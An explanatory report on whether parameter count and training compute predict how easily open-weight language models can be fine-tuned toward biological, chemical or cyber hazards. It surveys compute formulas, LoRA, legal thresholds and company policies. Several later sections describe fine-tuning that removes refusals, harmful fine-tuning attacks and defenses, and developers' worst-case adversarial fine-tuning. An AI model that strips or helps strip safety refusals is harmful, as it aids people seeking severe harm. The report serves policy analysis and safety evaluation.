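# Do model size and training compute predict how easily a model can be fine-tuned into dangerous capabilities?

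## Model size, training compute and fine-tuning

A large language model continues a passage of text by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next fragment is and picking one, which lets it produce answers, computer code or plans. Two common measures of its scale are its parameter count, which is the number of adjustable values inside it, and its training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Some laws and release policies single out models by one of these measures, on the reasoning that larger models are more capable and therefore more dangerous if misused.

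Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of data or tasks, complicates that reasoning. Once a developer has published a model, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune it for purposes the developer never intended. A threshold of size or compute guards against this misuse only if size or compute predicts what further training can achieve, and at what cost. The concern is hazardous capabilities, meaning skills that could materially help someone cause severe harm, mainly by biological, chemical or cyber means.

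### Parameters, tokens and the two stages of training

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a model as a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose arrangement is called the architecture. Most of the weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices, by which the program multiplies its input. A single weight rarely means anything, and a fact or skill is usually spread over a great many of them. Today's leading models have a trillion or more weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an account by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab of its fine-tuning experiments.

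Models read and write text as tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted 22.9 billion tokens in a collection of 16.2 billion words, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Their measure of model size leaves out the embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers before the main computation starts. Other researchers count all parameters, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) treats this difference as a source of confusion between studies. For a model with many billions of parameters, though, the embeddings are usually a small part of the total.

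Training begins with pre-training. The model predicts the next token of a document, and a procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Developers repeat this over a general collection of text, which now runs to tens of trillions of tokens. Post-training follows and uses a much smaller, narrower set of data to teach the model, for example, to answer questions or decline harmful requests. Developers do most of their own fine-tuning at this stage, and an outsider who downloads the finished model can fine-tune it further.

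Post-training has usually used much less compute than pre-training. Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at around 1 per cent of pre-training compute, and the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14 per cent. Yet they also cite estimates that post-training enhancements, which include more than fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. Evidently, compute used after pre-training does not improve capability at the same rate as compute used during it.

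### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed of the computer. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that rate.

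Nobody needs to watch the processors to arrive at a figure for a whole training run. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derived the factor of six from the way a model handles one token. On the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much, or 4N. Together that makes 6N per token, and D tokens make 6ND.

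The formula leaves out the operations needed to compare the tokens of a passage with one another, which matter little when passages are short relative to the width of the model. It also leaves out any calculations that engineers choose to repeat. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) puts the actual compute of its pre-training runs at about 8.32ND, over a third more than the formula gives, largely because the software computed some intermediate results twice to save memory. An error of that size rarely matters when comparing models whose compute differs by factors of ten or a hundred.

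Since C depends on the product of parameters and training tokens, the same amount of compute can train very different models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded that developers were making their models too large and training them on too few tokens. It predicted that the compute used for an earlier model, Gopher, could have trained a better model, four times smaller, on four times as many tokens. The researchers then trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens (about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula), and it outperformed Gopher.

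This work produced a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. The rule minimises prediction error for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers now deliberately train them far past this ratio, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Models with the same parameter count can therefore differ greatly in training compute. Training a model with one billion parameters takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP on 20 billion tokens and a thousand times as much on 20 trillion. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models treat compute as a combined measure of model size and dataset size, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

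Model size is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. For these models, N in the formula means active parameters, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) uses it this way to estimate the training compute of published models. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains that the forward pass then takes two operations per active parameter for each token, although whoever runs the model still has to store all the experts.

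A model's total parameter count can be much larger than its active count. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has roughly 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones, so using the total in 6ND would overstate its training compute about tenfold. For the design that *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) studied, training compute did not depend on the number of experts, so a developer could add experts and raise the parameter count without raising the compute.

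### Open weights

Many of the best-known models are closed, meaning that the weights stay on the company's computers and customers send in text and receive text back. The company can watch for misuse, shut an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and further train the weights of an open-weight model. The term "open-source" refers instead to publishing the source code, which may or may not accompany the weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that the developer can't see what happens when a user runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

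Releasing a model's weights also can't be undone, because the files are copied to private machines and cloud accounts in many countries. A developer can take down the original page or issue a safer version, but neither changes the copies people already hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible for this reason, and O'Brien and colleagues open their paper by quoting its 2025 edition, which says there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" of the existing copies. Any judgement about what a model might become after further training therefore has to come before release, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tests for that stage among its priorities, including deliberately retraining a model for harm.

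None of this makes open release a mistake in general, because it lets researchers examine models directly and gives people without large budgets something to build on. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit it. But the open-weight models available for fine-tuning are strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that the best ones trail the best closed models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

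### Supervised, low-rank and reinforcement fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies text for the model to imitate, such as questions with good answers or plain documents on a subject. As in pre-training, the model predicts each token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the supplied token more probable. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a search for a change ΔΦ to the pre-trained weights Φ₀ that maximizes the log-probability of the target text. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, so ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model has parameters.

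Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces how many numbers fine-tuning has to train. It freezes a weight matrix W, which has d rows and k columns, and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r (the rank) is a small number. Training adjusts only A and B, which together hold r(d + k) numbers, compared with dk in W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues could train as little as 0.01 per cent of that number. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file that records the change to the model shrank to 35 megabytes.

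LoRA saves far less arithmetic than memory, because every token still has to pass through all the frozen weights. Full fine-tuning takes about 6N operations per token for a model with N parameters. The backward pass accounts for about 4N of these, half to carry the error back through the layers and half to compute an adjustment for each weight. LoRA skips most of the second half, which leaves roughly 4N operations per token in total. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments, gives a matching figure of about 67 per cent of the compute of full fine-tuning.

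Thinking Machines Lab varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. LoRA learned less efficiently when the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the weight matrices altered by each method and found very different structure, so models with equal scores might still differ on tasks that nobody had tested.

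In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of imitating text. A scorer grades the attempts, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematical problem, and the update makes the better ones more probable. This works with full fine-tuning or with LoRA. Each graded attempt carries very little information, perhaps a single bit for right or wrong, even if it runs to thousands of tokens. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that reinforcement learning takes in about a thousandth as much information per token as supervised training. In one of its experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which at one bit per attempt gave it about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Behaviour can still change visibly. In a larger run on harder mathematics, the models began to backtrack and check their own work.

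The experimenters graded a group of attempts at the same problem and subtracted the group's average from each grade. If every attempt fails, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This method therefore works only if the starting checkpoint, the saved state of the model from which fine-tuning begins, already succeeds occasionally. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't require this, because the trainer can supply text on subjects absent from the model's earlier training data. Reinforcement learning also needs additional forward passes to generate the attempts, so 6ND underestimates the compute it uses.

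### A worked example

Consider a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, figures that come from the work of O'Brien and colleagues on removing subjects from training data. The estimate for its pre-training is

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

Full fine-tuning of the same model on 305 million tokens, a count that covers two passes over the same text, takes

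6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (305 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or 0.055 per cent of the first amount. On a single A100 at its rated speed, which real training never sustains, pre-training would last more than two years and the fine-tuning about eleven hours. The parameter count cancels out of the percentage, which is simply 305 million tokens divided by 550 billion. A model ten times larger with the same token counts would need ten times the compute at both stages, and the fine-tuning would still come to 0.055 per cent.

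Fine-tuning can add only a tiny percentage to a model's total training text and compute, yet greatly increase its training text on one subject. Suppose that one pre-training token in ten thousand dealt with a narrow branch of science. The model would have processed 55 million tokens on it, and fine-tuning on 305 million more would raise that total more than sixfold. If the developer had removed the subject from the pre-training data, nearly all the model's training text on it would come from fine-tuning. Neither token counts nor compute figures, here 2.3 × 10²² FLOP for pre-training and a further 1.3 × 10¹⁹ for fine-tuning, show how much skill the added text produces.

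## What the thresholds in laws and release policies count

Most government thresholds count the compute used to train the whole model and are set at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning adds so little compute that it rarely pushes a model over them. Some rules also count later training, but mainly when the original developer does it. An outsider who fine-tunes a downloaded model will rarely meet a threshold.

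Lawmakers like compute because developers can estimate it before training begins, and nobody has to agree on a test of danger first. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes it as a simple but imprecise way to pick out models that deserve closer attention. Crossing a threshold usually means the developer has to report to a government, run tests or publish its safety plans, and seldom makes the model unlawful. Researchers dispute how well compute still tracks capability, and the rules also differ in what they count.

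### Executive Order 14110 and the NTIA report

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the US Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing powerful models, including the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Until the department set the technical conditions for reporting, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. This thousandfold difference makes sense only if the subject of the training data matters as well as the amount of computation.

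To count as a "dual-use foundation model" under the order, a model had to have at least "tens of billions of parameters" and either perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or be easy to modify so that it did. A model could meet this definition even if it had safeguards against misuse. The drafters therefore regarded ease of modification as part of the danger, but the 10²⁶ reporting threshold did not measure it. The parameter minimum also excluded small models, such as the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the worked example above, however easily someone could modify them.

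Pistillo and Villalobos found nothing in the order on whether fine-tuning compute counted towards the 10²⁶ threshold. The omission had little practical effect, since no known model had reached it by the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order also called for a report on open weights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published in July 2024. It advised the government not to restrict the release of weights for now, but to gather evidence on the risks and be ready to act if they grew. The report's *Geopolitical Considerations* section warned that countries of concern could use open models in military and intelligence work. It added that leading laboratories had already copied the architecture and training process of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, to build models of similar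 capability.

### Export controls and the White House tests

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of some closed models. The threshold was again 10²⁶ training operations. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the rule broadly excluded models whose weights were public. A company could therefore need a licence to send a model's weights to a customer abroad but not to publish them. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

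The exclusion makes some sense, because no licence can recall published weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. However, the exclusion meant that the rule put no limit on the models that outsiders can most easily fine-tune.

Outsiders also can't tell whether compute plays any part in choosing models for the present American testing programme, because its framework is secret. President Trump ordered the voluntary framework in June 2026. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that it would let companies give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing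 framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that it had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a starting date. The text was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Officials told the leading companies at a meeting on 4 August that the tests would not cover open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, a Reuters story. The story also described the tests as designed for models with sophisticated hacking capabilities, which suggests that the criterion is skill rather than size. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported, also from unnamed sources, that the exemption extended to Chinese models. In the same article, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that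 a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of completing its process.

### California and New York

California's legislature tried to regulate fine-tuning directly with Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. A copy fine-tuned with less would have been a "derivative" of the original. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that fine-tuning counted only if the starting model was already covered. A company could have started with a model trained with 10²⁵ operations and trained it much further without triggering this clause.

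In his veto message, Newsom questioned whether a threshold should be based on computation and cost rather than on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which kept the 10²⁶ figure but requires less of developers. Developers of frontier models must publish information about those models and report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law took effect in January 2026.

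Senate Bill 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting one large training programme into several stages. However, a person appears to qualify as a frontier developer only if they used the 10²⁶ operations themselves or intend to. If so, someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute would not take on the duties of the company that trained it.

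New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Unusually, the version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models made by distillation (training one model on another's outputs) if the teacher was a frontier model and the computing cost exceeded $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

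### The European Union's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Since August 2025, the provider of such a model, usually its developer, has had to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, track serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a count of about 20 models that appeared to exceed the threshold at the end of 2024. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other evidence, and can change the threshold as technology develops. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

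Recital 111, an explanatory passage of the Act, counts computation used before deployment for anything meant to enhance a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. A provider's own fine-tuning therefore very probably counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold. The recital does not settle what happens when a different company changes the model after its release.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a rule of thumb for companies that modify a general-purpose model. A company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The guidelines begin to treat a model as general-purpose at roughly 10²³ FLOP. The Commission calls the criterion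 indicative, so a modification close to the threshold could be judged either way.

Suppose someone spends one million dollars on fine-tuning an open-weight model that took exactly 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Renting a graphics processor (GPU) costs 2 dollars an hour, and each one performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is about 40 per cent of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100. The money buys 500,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8 × 10⁹ seconds of work, and so

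(1.8 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

A third of 10²⁵ is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times the fine-tuner's compute, so the fine-tuner does not become a provider. Reaching the threshold would require spending about $4.6 million on computation. This calculation assumes that the whole budget goes on the final training run and nothing on staff, data or failed attempts. Including those costs would put the fine-tuner further below the threshold.

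A million dollars nevertheless buys 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.7 trillion tokens if it uses all its parameters for each token. Fine-tuning this larger model on the 305 million tokens of the earlier worked example would cost less than 200 dollars and take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/26,000 of the one-third line.

Because the rule sets its threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute, the threshold rises with that compute. At the same prices, it is about $46,000 of fine-tuning for a model trained with 10²³ FLOP and $46 million for one trained with 10²⁶. If models trained with more compute are also more dangerous starting points, the rule allows the most fine-tuning where the risk is greatest.

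This would be a serious fault in a rule against misuse, but the one-third rule is meant to decide which of two companies must document a model and answer for it. A regulator would gain little by treating every small adaptation as a new product. Someone who meant to cause harm would be unlikely to register as a provider anyway. Under the AI Act, protection against that person depends on what the original provider did before releasing the weights.

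### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed a rule that would require companies to get a licence before exporting the weights or other core technology of certain AI models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the rule would cover any model with training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk also interprets the rule as an effort to protect intellectual property.

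Only the parameter and ranking conditions would matter at first. ChinaTalk reported that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and that the highest figure was roughly 2 × 10²⁵. But four models exceeded 2 trillion parameters. Chinese developers are short of computing power and often build mixture-of-experts models, whose total parameter count is high for the compute they need.

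One of the four is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which, going by its name, has 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, well beyond the tens of trillions that developers now use. Whether the draft covers this model therefore depends on whether the threshold counts compute or total parameters. ChinaTalk notes that counting parameters has a weakness too, because a developer can design a model with just under 2 trillion.

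Accounts of the draft differ on the role of "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak may endanger national security or public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) ties the parameter condition to training on such data, while Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists the data as a separate ground for control. Colville also describes an outright ban on exporting systems with high success rates at writing and running malicious code or escaping from sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test software. That ban would depend on measured skill, regardless of model size.

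The draft would restrict open-weight models less. It excludes technology that is already public, and the government promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for open-source exports. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, was released in July 2026, so the rule would not cover the published version. According to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, while the ministries took comments on the licensing plan until 15 November.

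*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights. An earlier CNAS article, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), raised a problem for every such rule. Without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some judgements may be wrong, and an open model that clears "a badly drawn line" spreads worldwide.

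### Company policies based on compute growth

Three leading developers once used growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods, to decide when to repeat their safety tests. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations at every doubling. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required them after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a goal of one round at every sixfold increase. Triggers like these rise as models use more compute, unlike a fixed legal threshold.

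Fine-tuning uses too little compute to trigger new tests even when the threshold is a doubling of compute, so two of the companies set time intervals for it. Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic started with the same interval and changed it to six months in October 2024. Both companies evidently expected fine-tuning to add capability that a measure of compute would miss. The tests covered the companies' own improvements, though, and were not a forecast of what outsiders might do with published weights.

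Companies have since moved away from these numerical triggers. Google DeepMind left the sixfold and three-month figures out of the second version of its policy, in February 2025, and OpenAI dropped the doubling rule when it revised its framework that April. The fourfold figure comes from versions of Anthropic's policy that predate its February 2026 rewrite.

| Rule | Quantity | Value | Treatment of fine-tuning | Status |
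|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute; parameters | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological sequence data; "tens of billions" of parameters | Unspecified | Revoked January 2025 |
| US export rule on model weights | Training compute of closed models | 10²⁶ operations | Models with public weights exempt | Rescinded May 2025 |
| White House testing framework | Unpublished | Unpublished | Open-weight models reportedly exempt | Voluntary; finalised August 2026 |
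| California SB 1047 | Training compute and cost | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million, on a covered model only | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | Developer's later fine-tuning counts | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | Amended to resemble SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |
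| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Cumulative training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | Fine-tuning before deployment counts | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU guidelines on modifiers | Modification compute as a share of the original's | One third | Fine-tuner becomes a provider above this share | Indicative; published July 2025 |
| China's draft export controls | Training compute, parameters or ranking | 10²⁶ FLOP, 2 trillion or top ten | Unclear | Draft of October 2026 |
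| Early company frameworks | Growth in effective compute | Twofold (OpenAI), fourfold (Anthropic), sixfold (Google DeepMind) | Tests at set intervals (Anthropic, Google DeepMind) | Dropped by OpenAI and Google DeepMind; rewritten by Anthropic |

### Proposals for closing the gaps

While Executive Order 14110 was still in force, Pistillo and Villalobos worried that a developer might keep a model just under a threshold and then improve it by fine-tuning. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. Counting every operation would close the loophole more fully, but it would cover too many models for any regulator to follow. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

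They derived that figure from the experiments behind Chinchilla, the model described earlier. A model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, fell there roughly in proportion to C^−0.15, where C is training compute. Results varied by about 1 per cent by chance, so the authors took a 2 per cent fall in loss as the smallest improvement that one could trust. The necessary increase in compute follows from

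0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4 per cent more, which they rounded up to 15.

The calculation concerns average error over general text, which limits what the proposal can do about hazardous capabilities, because a model may improve greatly in one narrow field while its average error hardly changes. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite test scores for three fine-tuned model families, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, as evidence that fine-tuning can matter a good deal, particularly in narrow tasks. In all three cases the fine-tuning took less than 10 per cent of the training compute and would not have counted. They also quote an observation that one method greatly improved performance on some tasks for 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original cost.

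Their stated aim was to tell legitimate fine-tuning from disguised retraining, and 15 per cent is a reasonable line for that purpose. It would catch a company that evades a threshold on a large scale, but not the million-dollar project above, which adds only 7 per cent to the training compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP model.

One of their illustrations is also wrong. They write that the rule would make the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations apply to models developed with 1.5 × 10²⁵, but 15 per cent more training would bring such a model to only about 1.7 × 10²⁵. A developer would have to start from about 8.7 × 10²⁵ to pass 10²⁶ with that much extra training.

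Reusing an existing model can save far more compute than fine-tuning adds. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and two related techniques from reinforcement learning let a developer match an existing model with as little as a tenth of the compute. They suggest covering every model whose teacher (the existing model it learned from) exceeded the threshold, or dividing the threshold by ten for models built this way, which would lower it to 10²⁵ operations in the United States and 10²⁴ in the European Union. The evidence for a factor of ten is uneven. In one set of experiments they plot, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute than ordinary ones, which would justify dividing by 2.5. They cite a fiftyfold saving for another distilled model.

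A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and training those. Studies found that this technique reduced training compute by between 20 and 76 per cent. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the US threshold to 5 × 10²⁵ operations or, more cautiously, 2 × 10²⁵. The European figures would again be a tenth of these.

Pistillo and Villalobos's last proposal is to count the computation a model uses to answer a request. Using a hundred to a thousand times more of it, for instance by producing many answers and choosing the best, can make up for about a hundred times less training compute. They would convert the extra computation into its training equivalent and add it to the total, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might count as one trained with 10²⁶. They concede that this would be hard to enforce because hundreds of models would need monitoring. Enforcement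 may be impossible for open-weight models, since each user decides how much computation to use on an answer, after the developer has compared the model with any threshold.

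## What it means for a hazard to be easy to fine-tune

People who call a model easy to fine-tune for harmful use may mean that it quickly stops refusing harmful requests, that it needs little training to reach a given level of skill, or that it can become very skilled. A size or compute threshold might predict one of these without predicting the others.

### Refusal removal, fine-tuning cost and the fine-tuned ceiling

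Refusal removal is fine-tuning or editing that stops a model from refusing harmful requests without teaching it new skills. Its difficulty is the amount of data or compute it requires.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures a model's willingness and skill separately, then multiplies the two. Willingness is how often the model responds to dangerous questions, and skill is how well it scores on harmless questions that stand in for them. If a model answers 5 per cent of dangerous questions and scores 80 per cent on the harmless ones, the product is 4 per cent. Removing every refusal raises the product to 80 per cent but no higher, because only the willingness has changed. For a model that scores 30 per cent on the harmless questions, the limit would be 30 per cent. According to the paper, the product may overstate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless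 substitutes.

Fine-tuning cost is the least data or compute that brings a starting checkpoint to a set score on a hazardous task. For a checkpoint θ, a task T and a target score τ,

F(θ, T, τ) = min { c(m) : S(m(θ)) ≥ τ }

where m is any known method of fine-tuning, including its choice of data, m(θ) is the model that the method produces, S is that model's score on T, and c(m) is what the method uses, in tokens, examples or FLOP. If no known method reaches τ, the cost is infinite.

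The fine-tuned ceiling is the best score that a checkpoint reaches within a set budget b:

K(θ, T, b) = max { S(m(θ)) : c(m) ≤ b }.

Both formulas describe the same curve of best achievable score against budget. F gives the budget needed to reach a given score, and K gives the best score achievable with a given budget. The curves of two models can cross, so the model that needs a smaller budget to reach a modest score may need a larger one to reach a high score.

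*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition. It measures how hard a task is for a model by the length of the shortest program that reaches a set score when given access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training data or a set of changes to the weights. One program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the pre-trained Olmo3-32B to 72.2 per cent on a test of grade-school mathematics. Without such a program, none of the pre-trained models in the study scored above 30 per cent.

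However, they counted only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. Someone who wants to misuse a model must also do that work, so F counts data or compute instead of bits.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure to open-weight models by comparing the length of the shortest program for an unsafe task with and without access to the weights. If the difference is small, publishing the weights does not make the task easier. However, they acknowledge that the length without any model is hard to estimate. It is more practical to compare a new model with those already public, since its release makes the task easier for an attacker only if its F is below that of every model the attacker can already download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes a similar comparison, but of test scores rather than F. On most of its biology tests,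 some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b.

### Why measured costs are upper bounds

If a team brings a model to the target score with 500 examples, fine-tuning requires at most 500 examples, and another team may need only 50. A failed attempt rules out only the method that the team tried. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that no procedure can compute the true minimum of their measure, so all their figures are upper bounds. Fine-tuning experiments also give only upper bounds on the resources needed, because nobody can try every method on every selection of data. A measured ceiling is likewise a lower bound on the best score possible within the budget.

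The bounds can change a lot. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a method that matched or exceeded human supervision on a variety of tasks without using human labels. An earlier estimate of how many human-labelled examples were needed would then fall to zero, although the model had not changed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability applies only to one testing configuration unless it specifies how the testers elicited the capability. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the choice of elicitation method affected results on certain tasks much more than the choice of model version.

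Research on defences has produced similar definitions, based on how well a model resists harmful fine-tuning. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets a limit on acceptable harmfulness and calls a model strongly resistant if no amount of training takes it past that limit. A weakly resistant model passes the limit only after a certain number of training steps, and the defender tries to raise that number beyond the attacker's budget. The number of steps is therefore another measure of how much fine-tuning an attack requires. However, the framework covers both undoing safeguards and learning a new harmful task, so a single figure for resistance could refer to either.

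*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a weak kind of defence. The defence slowed harmful fine-tuning, but harmfulness rose when the simulated attacker trained more aggressively. Testing with only a small training budget would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025, its staff used the company's own training systems to fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyber operations. They concluded that it did not reach the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This is good evidence about attackers with the same methods or worse ones. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's account of the tests, raises the question of how much the scores could rise with stronger methods,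 and how easily outsiders could use those methods after release. The published weights stay the same while methods improve, so the maximum capability an attacker can reach on a given budget can only rise.

### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

Fine-tuning elicits a skill if the model already has it but fails to show it, and teaches the skill if the model lacks it. The difference affects how much fine-tuning a model needs. However, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with the skill and a model without it can start with the same score. Both then improve with training, so a graph of their accuracy may not distinguish them either.

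They propose measuring how much general information a model absorbs from its training examples. Before the model trains on an example, the experimenter records its loss on the correct answer, which is the number of bits of surprise. An answer to which the model gave a probability of one eighth has a loss of 3 bits. The excess description length (EDL) over n examples is

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

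where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before training on it, and L is the final model's average loss on new examples.

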